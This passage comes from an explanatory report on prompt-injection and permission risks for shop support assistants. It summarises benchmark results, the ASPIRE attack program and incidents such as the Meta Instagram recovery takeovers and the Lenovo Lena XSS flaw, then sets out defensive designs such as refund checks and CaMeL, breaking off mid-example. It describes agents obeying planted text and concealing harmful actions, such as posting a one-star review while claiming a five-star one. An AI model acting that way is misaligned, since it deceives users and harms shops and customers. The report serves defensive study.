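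The benchmark has 4,280 queries, 480 of which request information the assistant should refuse to give. A third of these are for other customers' details, such as phone numbers or orders. The rest are for internal performance data or confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing. GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused or otherwise recognised that the information was confidential.

All the models tested, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed "near-zero" confidentiality awareness. Adding confidentiality instructions helped but often made the assistants worse at their ordinary tasks.

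The judge looked for a refusal, so near-zero awareness means that the assistants almost never refused. It doesn't mean that they leaked nearly everything, because an assistant that tried to answer but fetched the wrong record would also have failed. Such errors were probably common, since the leading assistants completed only about 58% of ordinary tasks even when the user gave all the details in one message.

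The result is still a warning for a shop that connects its assistant with a service credential, because someone may be able to get another customer's data without an attack. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Instructions planted in content

The largest test of indirect injection was a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each attempt placed text in something an AI agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without revealing it in the final reply.

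Attacks succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when agents called tools for tasks such as online shopping, healthcare and finance, 3.1% when they operated a computer screen, and 2.5% when they were coding.

Attack success rates varied a lot between models, as they did in Kaya and colleagues' study of chatbot plugins. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A shop therefore can't judge a model's resistance to attacks from its ranking on general benchmarks.

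In one of the 41 scenarios, a shopper asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review of a product. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, including one planted by the attacker that contains text disguised as a change in the platform's policy. The attacker wants the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the shopper that it posted the five-star review.

Dziemian and colleagues show one successful attack but give no success rate for this scenario. The harmful action needs the same tool as the shopper's own request, so removing unnecessary tools wouldn't prevent it. The shop's code could instead show the shopper the exact review and ask for approval before publishing it.

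The researchers consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Competitors could see the conversation and knew which tool call they needed to trigger, which an outsider usually wouldn't. The organisers had also switched off the filters that some companies use with their models.

But that upper bound counts only concealed attacks, and a shop loses money on a fraudulent refund whether or not the assistant's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its rate for concealed attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two of the most resistant models, did so in 1 to 3%. The attempts also include beginners' early drafts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often than the average.

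All 13 models date from 2025, and some evidence suggests that later models resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

#### An attack program against newer models

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. ASPIRE is a program that searches for weaknesses in an AI agent for the agent's developer. It reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and works out which harmful actions might be possible. It then writes both the planted text and the innocent request that will lead the agent to read it. It uses the result of each test to decide what to try next, for up to 128 tests per run.

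One of the seven simulated environments is a shop whose tools cover the cart, checkout, order history and refunds. Attacks there succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash 27% to 42% of the time, depending on which model ran the attack program and how the agent was set up. The range for DeepSeek V4 Flash was 26% to 45%. The highest rate in any environment was 78%, against an agent that used the workplace chat service Slack.

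Older attack programs had average success rates of at most 0.7% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. One of them, VeriGrey, had succeeded in about 38% of shopping tests on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though success was measured slightly differently. A developer who tested the newer model only with these programs could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the older programs had to work with fixed user requests, while ASPIRE could write its own. This matters most for refunds and checkouts, where He and colleagues instructed the attack-writing model to have the user's request authorise the action. An assistant just told to process a refund is presumably easier to misdirect than one asked where a parcel is. The paper gives no separate success rate for refunds or checkouts, so the 26 to 45% can't be read as the chance of a fraudulent refund.

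These percentages also come from a program that returns to weaknesses it has already found, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. ASPIRE misused only 7 of the shop's 23 tools that change something. He et al. attribute this to steps the agent has to complete before using many of the others, but they caution that a failed attack doesn't prove a tool is safe.

The searches were cheap. In the group of environments that includes the shop, each distinct weakness cost between $0.68 and $2.00 to find.

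### What a low rate means over many attempts

When attempts are this cheap, an attacker can keep trying until one works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

With a 2% success rate and 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the same formula to the highest and lowest rates in the competition.

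| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% (the invented shop) | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even if only 0.5% of attacks succeed, the hypothetical shop, which has 1,000 hostile conversations a month, should expect about five successful attacks a month and will almost certainly have at least one.

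Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's estimate of the risk can be too high or too low. The estimate is too high when someone repeats the same attack. Suppose 2% of hostile messages always work and the other 98% never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 2% chance of success, compared with the formula's 87% for sending 100 different messages.

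Nakash and colleagues' airline results show a milder version of this. Their attacker succeeded 70.0% of the time with one try at a task, 79.2% with two and 83.8% with three. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have been 91% with two and 97% with three. Probably some tasks were easy and others nearly impossible, so another try at a hard one added little.

Risk can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in 13 of those scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and competitors had spread their efforts evenly, attackers would have failed in only about seven scenarios, rather than the actual 24. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a shop can't tell from a model's average rate whether its own refund process is especially vulnerable.

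The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. After a first success, repeating the same attack may have a 50% chance of working rather than 0.5%.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that worked in other scenarios or on other models. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates from 44 to 81% depending on the model. He and colleagues measured a similar effect when they let their program reuse lessons from earlier runs, which raised its success rate by about seven percentage points on average.

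A shop can make later attempts less likely to succeed by blocking an account or fixing a flaw, but it has to notice the attack first. Guo and colleagues found that agents usually ignore a failed injection without mentioning it.

### What the tests don't compare

The five studies use such different measures that a shop can't rank them by success rate.

| Study | Attack | Tools | What counted | Result closest to order support | Models from |
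|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Agents Under Attack* | 100 direct injections, one reply each | None | The assistant agreed or claimed to comply | 13–17% for a shopping hotline | 2024–2025 |
| Nakash and colleagues | A deceptive customer, in a conversation of up to 30 turns | Simulated shop and airline | A forbidden action | 6.7–46.7% of retail runs skipped authentication | 2024 |
| Huang and colleagues | Plain requests for confidential data | Searches of a test customer database | A refusal, or a sign that the assistant knew the data was confidential | Near zero | 2024–2025 |
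| Dziemian and colleagues | Text planted by human competitors | Simulated tools, code projects and screens | A harmful action, usually also concealed | 4.8% in tool-use scenarios | 2025 |
| He and colleagues | Text planted by a program that adapts | Simulated shop and six other environments | The harmful result that the program intended | 26–45% in the shop | 2026 |

None of the five studies keeps the attack the same and changes only the assistant's permissions, so none isolates the effect of permissions on attack success. Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate it either. For example, attacks succeeded less often against the shopping hotline, which had no tools, than against the shop in He and colleagues' study, but the two tests also used different models, attackers and definitions of success.

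Luo and colleagues' comparison of full and reduced sets of tools comes closest, but it measured whether the assistant took any high-risk action, not how many customers' records or how much money an attack could reach. It also used attacks fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who finds the refund tool missing might target addresses instead.

A more useful test for shops would run the same attacks on one model in several versions of a shop. In one version, the assistant could read only the signed-in customer's orders. In others, it could read any order, issue one capped refund, or issue refunds without a limit. The researchers would record the orders disclosed and the money moved in each version, then let the attackers adapt and try again. Dziemian and colleagues already have a method for running the fixed attacks, since they replayed one set against different models. No experiment has yet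 checked the calculated fifty-fold difference between wide and narrow refund access at the invented shop.

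## What has gone wrong in deployed assistants?

Real incidents can't replace that experiment, because the attack differs from case to case, but they show what people have done to assistants in public use. The best documented is the takeover of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in spring 2026. It is the only case here with confirmed criminal abuse of a support assistant's power to change accounts. In the other cases, researchers found a flaw with no known victims or attacked a copy they had built, or a chatbot promised a customer something it had no power to deliver.

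### Meta's support assistant

This Instagram assistant could change account details, a power that a shop might well consider giving its own assistant. When Meta launched it globally in March 2026, the company said it could, among other things, reset passwords and update profile settings for users (Meta, 2026). A Meta product page also lists changing a user's contact information. At the invented shop, changing account emails was part of level 5, the widest access.

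Most of these actions were available only on Facebook at first, but Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. Account recovery is harder to secure than a question about a parcel because a locked-out person can't sign in. The system therefore has no credential tied to the customer and has to establish who they are in some other way.

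Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how this went wrong. A locked-out user could ask the recovery tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the one on the account, but it sent links to unrelated addresses. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

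Press accounts differ on what the assistant did with the new email address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first reported the story, describes a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant in the hackers' video linked the address and then sent a one-time code to it. Meta's letter covers only the reset link, so it is unclear whether the assistant changed the address on the account or just sent a message to the wrong place, though the owner lost the account either way.

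The hackers also seem to have disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects this with an earlier statement from Meta that its systems were getting better at recognising users' devices and familiar locations. The person making a request can fake their apparent location, much as they can fake caller ID, so a familiar location proves very little, though an unfamiliar one may still be a useful warning sign.

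#### How many accounts, and for how long

According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta dated the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, which works out to an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. The real pace was probably uneven, because instructions spread widely on the messaging service Telegram only at the end of May. The breach may also have started earlier, since Engadget reports that 404 Media found Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

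this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the total as "at least" 20,225, but "at most" seems closer to what Meta meant. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound, because some of the logins after a reset may have been by the real owners. The national total presumably uses the same method.

The count includes only accounts that someone probably entered. It excludes accounts where attackers triggered a reset but were stopped by two-factor authentication. Nobody has published the number of attempts, so there is no success rate to compare with the percentages from controlled tests.

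#### What the attackers got

Attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account and a senior US Space Force official's account with pro-Iranian images and messages. They also seized the account of the beauty retailer Sephora, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). A shop can therefore be harmed by another company's badly protected support assistant.

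Other attackers wanted money. Short Instagram names sell for high prices, and the hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* also reports that hackers advertised stolen names for sale on Telegram.

The harm to ordinary users is harder to measure. The accounts gave access to private messages, contact details, dates of birth and linked services, but Meta told Nebraska it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at. One victim, the security researcher Jane Wong, told Reuters that recovery took only 5 to 10 minutes, but she used to work at Meta, so her experience may not be typical. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

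#### The fix

Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled every reset link the faulty route had produced. It made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. Before relaunching the tool, it plans to add the missing check that the address a person gives matches the account's existing details. It is also reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms.

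The repair may have taken longer than this suggests. Meta announced on 1 June that it had resolved the issue, but The Next Web writes that takeovers reportedly continued afterwards. Neither that report nor Meta's letter makes clear whether those were new attacks or old ones discovered late.

The attack failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, according to both the hackers and a correction to Engadget's story. It failed because the login system required the second factor after the assistant had finished, and the assistant could not waive it. A shop whose customers log in with only a password would not have had this protection.

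### Was it prompt injection or a missing check?

Experts who spoke to Reuters described the Meta takeovers as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies. In his view, the mistake was to let a support bot hand over an account in a single step.

Whether this was direct injection depends on what Meta had told the model to do, and the public accounts don't include the model's instructions. If Meta told it to accept whatever address the user gave and relied on other software to check the address, then the attackers didn't override the model's instructions, and the other software failed. But if Meta told the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the attackers' messages got it to ignore that rule, this was direct injection.

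The evidence favours the first explanation. The request in 404 Media's video contains no fake notice from management or disguised command, and a real user who had lost access to an old mailbox might type something similar. Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and writes that the tool "worked properly". That description is odd because the tool sent reset links to strangers, but it makes sense if "tool" means only the chat component.

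Meta has some interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than an AI product it is still expanding. But its explanation, a failure to compare two email addresses, is unflattering and fits its plan to correct a check in code. Reuters also quotes a security executive, Brian Westnedge of Red Sift, who blames Meta for letting the model take privileged actions without privileged access controls.

On this reading, the assistant was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, except that it received an account name and an email address instead of a file name.

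The label affects what a shop would fix. A shop that classifies the case as prompt injection might buy a filter that looks for hostile instructions, but such a filter would have had little to detect in a polite request for a reset link. The comparison in code would have blocked the takeover under either explanation.

The AI may have had little to do with it. A plain web form that skipped the same comparison would have been just as vulnerable, and Ian Goldin of Lumen's Black Lotus Labs pointed out to Krebs on Security that criminals have long talked human support staff into handing over accounts. I expect the main difference was speed, but I can't confirm that from the filings.

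Meta advertised replies in under five seconds at any hour, which helps an attacker working through a list of accounts as much as an honest user.

### Flaws that researchers found in live assistants

#### Lenovo's Lena

Lena, a customer service chatbot on the computer maker Lenovo's website, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2025. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the outlet's researchers used a single chat message to get Lena to include web code in a reply. Lenovo's system saved the reply without removing the code, and any browser that later opened the conversation ran it. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a long-standing type of web flaw in which a site runs code that an outsider supplied.

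The code could send the attacker a session cookie, the piece of data that keeps a person logged in to a website. A public chat user's cookie is of little use to an attacker, but Lena could pass a conversation to a human support worker, whose browser would run the same code and send the attacker the worker's cookie. The attacker might then have been able to enter the support system as that worker and read other customers' chats.

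Lena's own permissions hardly mattered here. Cybernews mentions no order or account tools, so someone reviewing what the model could read and change might have judged it harmless. The attacker would have used the support worker's access instead, reaching it through the handover to a human, which is normally a safety measure.

Lenovo confirmed the flaw, said it had fixed it, and thanked the researchers for reporting it before any customers were at risk. Lenovo's confirmation makes the evidence stronger than a security company's word alone, but only for part of the reported attack. Cybernews reports capturing session cookies, but describes logging in to the support system only as something an attacker could do. Its researchers say they did not attempt the worst possibilities, such as running commands on Lenovo's machines.

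The remedies are mostly standard web security measures. Cybernews recommends removing code from both the customer's messages and the chatbot's replies, and restricting which outside resources the chat page can load. Developers who know not to display a stranger's code on a web page may still trust their company's own chatbot, even though its replies can contain code that a stranger asked for.

#### Eurostar

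The train operator Eurostar's chatbot had similar weaknesses but access to much less. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the security company Pen Test Partners found that an attacker could alter earlier messages in a conversation, get past the chatbot's restrictions, extract internal system information and insert web code into its replies. Altering earlier messages resembles the forged history that Kaya and colleagues found in chatbot plugins, so large companies can make this mistake too.

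Eurostar's chatbot handled general enquiries. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports Eurostar's claim that the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts or internal platforms and that no data was at risk. SiliconANGLE also writes that it had no link to sensitive customer data. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Eurostar has since addressed the flaws.

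Before the fix, Pen Test Partners struggled to get a response from Eurostar. It first reported the problems in mid-June 2025 through Eurostar's channel for such reports, got no answer, and followed up by email and then on LinkedIn. It published its findings on 22 December. A company that takes months to answer a security report may also be slow to notice an attack.

Not everyone accepts that these were vulnerabilities. mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models against attacks, argues that a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact, such as stolen data or an effect on another user. By that standard, most of the Eurostar findings were expected model behaviour or opportunities to strengthen the system, and one was a minor web bug.

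That seems right about the harm shown, since someone who makes a chatbot misbehave in their own browser gains almost nothing if the chatbot has no access to private data. Lena meets the stricter standard more easily because the code could run in a support worker's browser.

But Pen Test Partners also warned that the same flaws could become serious if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings, personal information or accounts. A shop that dismisses a flaw because its assistant has no such access needs to reconsider the flaw when it adds that access. The person who adds the booking tool may never have seen the original report.

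#### An unnamed retailer

The case closest to online order support has the weakest evidence of the three. In July 2026, Rein Security, a security vendor, claimed to have found a problem in a retailer's live shopping assistant. It did not name the retailer, so outsiders can't ask the retailer whether the flaw was real, what the assistant could access or whether anyone has fixed it. The claim may be accurate, but it isn't enough for a shop to base a decision on.

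### Attacks on replicas

Researchers can go further with an assistant they have built themselves, because no real customer can be hurt. In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on a customer-service agent it had linked to a Salesforce test database. Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent and got it to disclose card data and book a free trip.

Tenable's result shows how both read and write permission can go wrong. The card data was available because the builders had put it where the agent could read it, which a real business can avoid. The free trip was possible because the agent had write permission and some influence over the price. If code had taken the price from a fixed list, the attacker could still have booked a trip, but not for free.

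The researchers chose the permissions and safeguards as well as the attack, so a replica can prove only that a particular design fails, not how many businesses use it. Both companies also sell security products, which gives them a reason to pick striking demonstrations but doesn't make them wrong.

### Promises from chatbots without tools

In the most famous retail case, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. Reuters describes this as tricking the bot "into selling" the car, but the chatbot had no access to other systems and could only agree to the price in text. The direct prompt injection succeeded, and its clearest harm was embarrassment.

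In February 2026, a British shop owner gave an unverified account of an incident involving a chatbot and an 80% discount. If true, it is worrying, because an order at that price could cost a small business a significant amount of money.

Claims about chatbots at McDonald's and Chipotle spread widely online, but Fast Company reported in April 2026 that the companies or their sources called them fabricated. A chat screenshot is easy to fake and doesn't show what the assistant could do beyond replying. But the Meta case also began with videos and screenshots on social media, and Willison had trouble believing it until several sources confirmed it, so it is risky to accept or dismiss such reports before checking them.

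*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is much better documented, but it involved a chatbot error rather than an attack. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said and ordered it to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees.

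The ruling probably gives less help to someone who tricks a chatbot into making a promise. Moffatt reasonably believed what the chatbot told him, and a person who manipulated a chatbot into offering a car for $1 would struggle to claim the same. Courts elsewhere also don't have to follow this tribunal's decision.

### What the record leaves out

The table lists each assistant's access and the harm that someone has confirmed or demonstrated. It omits the unnamed retailer and the unverified discount.

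| Case | Access behind the assistant | Harm shown | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery | Password resets | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | Meta, in notices to US states |
| Lenovo's Lena | Staff browsers, through the handover to a human | Captured session cookies | Cybernews; Lenovo confirmed the flaw |
| Eurostar's chatbot | No customer data, according to Eurostar | Altered messages and bypassed restrictions | Pen Test Partners; Eurostar fixed the flaws |
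| Zenity's replica | A Salesforce test database | A demonstration only | Zenity |
| Tenable's replica | Card data and bookings | Disclosed card data and a free trip, in a test | Tenable |
| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot | None | An offer of a car for $1 | Press reports |
| Air Canada's chatbot | None | About C$800 awarded to a passenger | A tribunal |

None of these cases is a confirmed large theft through a shop's order assistant. The closest in a live system is the fake approval for a $4,200 refund in De Ceukelaire's research. But these are a few prominent cases, so they are only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

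One reason is that disclosure rules cover some kinds of harm more than others. The number of stolen Instagram accounts is public because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data, and Meta wrote to Nebraska about just 37 people. A shop that lost £60,000 to fraudulent refunds, with nobody's data exposed, would usually have no similar duty to tell the public. It might record the loss as ordinary returns fraud without connecting it to the assistant.

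Abuse can also be hard to detect. According to Meta's own dates, the company took more than six weeks to discover the abuse of its recovery tool, even though the owner of a stolen account is likely to complain. Leaked order records are even harder to detect.

Surveys of websites, such as Kaya and colleagues' study of chatbot plugins, give a better idea of how common the weaknesses are, but they don't measure how many sites have been attacked. The ACTION AI Institute, which researches AI and cyber security, found three plugins, on more than 250 university websites, that exposed documents supplied by the sites' administrators. Some of those documents may not have been public.

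Researchers also have to avoid the actions that matter most to a shop, as Kaya and colleagues did with developer-defined tools. A tester who makes a live assistant refund them money without the shop's permission could be committing a crime. Independent research on live systems is therefore likely to reveal more about leaked prompts and forged messages than about refunds, cancellations and redirected parcels.

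## How can permissions be narrowed while the assistant stays useful?

A shop can limit what a hijacked assistant can do even if it doesn't know how often attackers try. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list of risks recommends that developers assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and that they constrain what the model can do and where its output can go. Ordinary code has to enforce these limits, because they must hold even when the model is following an attacker's instructions.

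### Excessive agency

An assistant has a weakness that OWASP calls excessive agency if wrong output from the model can lead to a damaging action, whether the cause was an injection, an ambiguous request or a hallucination. OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for its 2026 list, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third (OWASP, 2026).

One cause of excess access is too many functions. If a shop's developers try out a gift-card tool and leave it connected after dropping the idea, an injected prompt can still make the assistant call the tool. A tool that is too open-ended causes the same problem, such as one that can fetch any web address when the assistant only needs the courier's tracking page.

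Another cause is that a function the assistant needs has more permission than it requires. For example, an order lookup might connect with a key that can also edit orders, or with one that gives access to every customer's records when the assistant is serving only one customer.

The remaining cause is too much autonomy. An assistant has too much if the model's output can trigger a £400 refund without an independent check.

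Each cause needs its own fix. Deleting the gift-card tool doesn't fix the lookup's key, and a shop could fix both and still lose money through a refund tool that accepts any amount the model supplies.

### One refund, check by check

Suppose James Li's office chair has arrived and he asks to return it. He has signed in, so the application holds his customer number. The chair's list price was $180, but he had a discount and paid $150 with a gift card. The model calls the refund tool with an order number, an item and a reason. Code inside the refund function gets everything else from the shop's own records and runs these checks:

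| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to the signed-in customer | A stranger gets the model to refund someone else's order |
| The shop has delivered the order, the return window is open and nobody has refunded the item | A customer talks the model into a late or second refund |
| The shop calculates the amount | An injection makes the model refund $1,500 for a $150 chair |
| The money returns to the original payment method | An attacker diverts the refund to their own card or a new gift card |
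| The refund fits the limits per conversation, customer and day | An attacker repeats something that worked once |
| The shop logs the refund and can cancel it for a while | None directly, but staff can find an attack and undo part of it |

The amount is the simplest to protect. The refund tool has no input for it, so an attacker has no number to inflate. Code works it out instead:

**refund = price paid for the returned items − amount already refunded on them**

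For the chair, that is $150 − $0 = $150, whatever the conversation contains. Tenable's replica travel agent gave away a trip because the model could influence the price.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of the payment check. Its system keeps a structured record of what the assistant has learned and tests each proposed change against it. In a simulated shop, a customer returns an item bought with a gift card, and the model tries to send the refund to a credit card. The customer owns the order, the order has arrived, the item belongs to it, and the credit card is a valid one on the customer's profile, so a system that checked only those facts would have issued the refund. The payment rule rejects the call because the card isn't in the order's payment history. The model then explains the rule, and the customer accepts a refund to the gift card.

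That shop's rule also allows refunds to any gift card already on the customer's profile. This is convenient for honest customers, but its safety depends on how gift cards are added. If an injection could first add the attacker's card to the profile, the rule would allow a refund to it.

The checks have to run each time the model calls the tool, a principle OWASP calls complete mediation. If the code checked the order when the chat opened and reused the result later, a customer could open two chats, get both approved and collect two refunds. Even checks at the moment of payment can fail if two requests arrive together and both pass before either refund is recorded. The code should check and record the refund in one indivisible step, as banks do with withdrawals.

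#### Setting the limits

The three refund limits address different ways of repeating an attack. A limit of one refund per conversation stops an injection from making the model refund one order after another. A limit per customer, such as $300 in 30 days, still applies when an attacker starts a new conversation. An attacker with many accounts can get around the customer limit, but a daily limit for the whole shop caps the loss.

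If the assistant refuses every refund request once the daily limit is reached, an attacker can reach the limit on purpose to block refunds for everyone else until midnight. It seems better to alert staff and slow payments at that point. OWASP classes rate limits and logging as measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. Rate limits slow an attack, which gives staff more time to notice it.

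#### Logging and reversal

A log is most useful if it records what the code relied on: the customer number, the order's state, the rule that allowed the refund, the amount and the destination. The model's explanation is weaker evidence because an attacker may have influenced it.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the customer needs a record too. For a retail action, it proposes that this include an identifier, the authority and policy behind the action, its current state, who is responsible for reviewing it, and a remedy. The record also helps with security, because if a planted instruction cancels James Li's order, an email to his address on file may be the first warning anyone gets.

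Some actions are easy to reverse, such as an address change before dispatch. A card refund is harder to recover once the bank has processed it, but the shop can hold it in a queue for a few hours so that staff have time to cancel it. Most honest customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days.

#### Do the checks get in the way?

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this kind of enforcement on τ²-Bench, a later version of the simulated shop and airline. Every assistant had the written rules in its prompt, and in one condition software also checked its actions. The software blocked calls for reasons such as missing consent, an ineligible order or wrong refund details. In runs where it blocked calls, the assistants maintained their task success and followed the rules better. In 270 retail comparisons, the software had nothing to block. The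 customers weren't trying to hijack the model, so the results are better evidence about usefulness than about security.

The checks can contain mistakes. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build a working customer-service assistant. In one attempt, the AI builder sensibly put the ownership checks next to the calls to the shop's order system, but a legitimate cancellation failed because the order system named a field `orderStatus` and the code expected `status`. The finished assistant passed all ten of the builder's own tests but failed about two-fifths of the hidden tests, on rules that the builder's tests didn't cover.

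At least that error failed safely, since the customer didn't get the cancellation and no money moved. A shop should test its checks with requests that should fail as well as ones that should succeed, because people who benefit from a missing check won't complain about it.

### What the assistant sees and where it can send it

Refund checks don't protect James Li's home address. The shop can protect it by writing a lookup function that returns only the fields a question needs, which for "where is my order?" are the status and the tracking number. The address then never enters the model's input, so no injection can get it into a reply. When a customer asks to check the address, a separate function can return it, perhaps only the street name and part of the postcode.

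Reading and writing can also use separate credentials. OWASP's example of excessive permission is a tool that only reads data but connects to the database with an account that can also update and delete it. If the lookup function's key can only read, neither a bug in that function nor theft of its key can change orders. Separate keys don't stop a hijacked model from calling the refund tool with that tool's own working key, so the refund checks have to do that.

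Private data can still leak through the assistant's reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action or make the output leak private data, for example through a link. A shop's chat window therefore shouldn't load outside images and should open links only to the shop's and the courier's own sites. An email tool can send only to the address on file, with no input for a recipient. It can also use fixed templates, so that the model chooses one such as "refund confirmed" and code fills in the details.

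Fixed templates make emails duller, which seems acceptable for confirmations. But an assistant that writes individual apologies needs some free text, and any information it can access can end up there. In that case, limiting its access to information is better protection than using templates.

### Three designs for a furniture retailer

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and change how the model takes part in the conversation. They analyse three designs for a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They reason from how each design works, without an experiment.

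The mildest design adds a topic classifier, a separate program that refuses messages that aren't about furniture. It is expected to cause some false refusals but no severe loss of usefulness. Its security is weak because it classifies each message as a whole, so if a customer combines a question about sofas with an unrelated request, it may let both through. If the classifier is itself a language model, an attacker can also inject instructions into it.

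The action-selector design is much stricter. The developers write a list of requests that an honest customer might make, and the software looks for the one closest to the customer's message. It can do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For two embeddings a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

**similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)**

The score is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. "Where has my sofa got to?" should score high against "Where is my order?", so the software runs the order lookup and sends the result straight to the customer. If no question on the list scores high enough, the software refuses the request.

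An attacker can word a message so that it matches the wrong entry, but can't make the software do anything that isn't on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this acceptable because the listed requests are presumably all safe to run. In a shop, though, "Refund my last order" is safe only if the refund function makes its own checks. The list also makes the assistant less useful, because it wrongly blocks any honest request the developers didn't think of, and in customer service there could be quite a lot of those.

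A more general version of this pattern lets a language model choose from the list without ever seeing the results. The example actions for a customer-service chatbot are modest: fetching a link to the last order, or directing the customer to the settings page to change a password. The link seems underrated, because the customer opens the order on the shop's website, behind the ordinary login, and the assistant needs no permission to read it.

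Context minimisation is for shops that want the model to turn a raw result into a friendly reply. The model first translates the customer's message into a specific request, such as a price lookup. The software then deletes the message and gives the model only the request and the result. For example, if a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the software removes that instruction before the model writes the quote.

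The paper doesn't separately assess how useful this design is for the furniture shop, but its medical example shows the trade-off. A chatbot that discards the patient's message can respond only to what its summary of that message includes. The summary can also carry an injection, and deleting it too makes the reply even less personal. For order support, a fixed form with an order number and a request type would leave an attacker little room to inject instructions, though an upset customer might find the replies cold.

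Context minimisation also deletes only the customer's text. If the lookup returns a product review that contains instructions, the model will still read them when it writes the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

### CaMeL

Some tasks require an assistant to read untrusted text and then act. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others introduced in 2025, is designed to keep that text from determining which actions the assistant takes. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model plans the work without ever seeing untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan.

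Suppose a support worker asks an assistant to email James Li the new delivery date from the courier's latest message:

1. The privileged model reads the worker's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program: find the message, extract the date, email it to the customer.
2. The interpreter fetches the courier's message and stores it in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see it.
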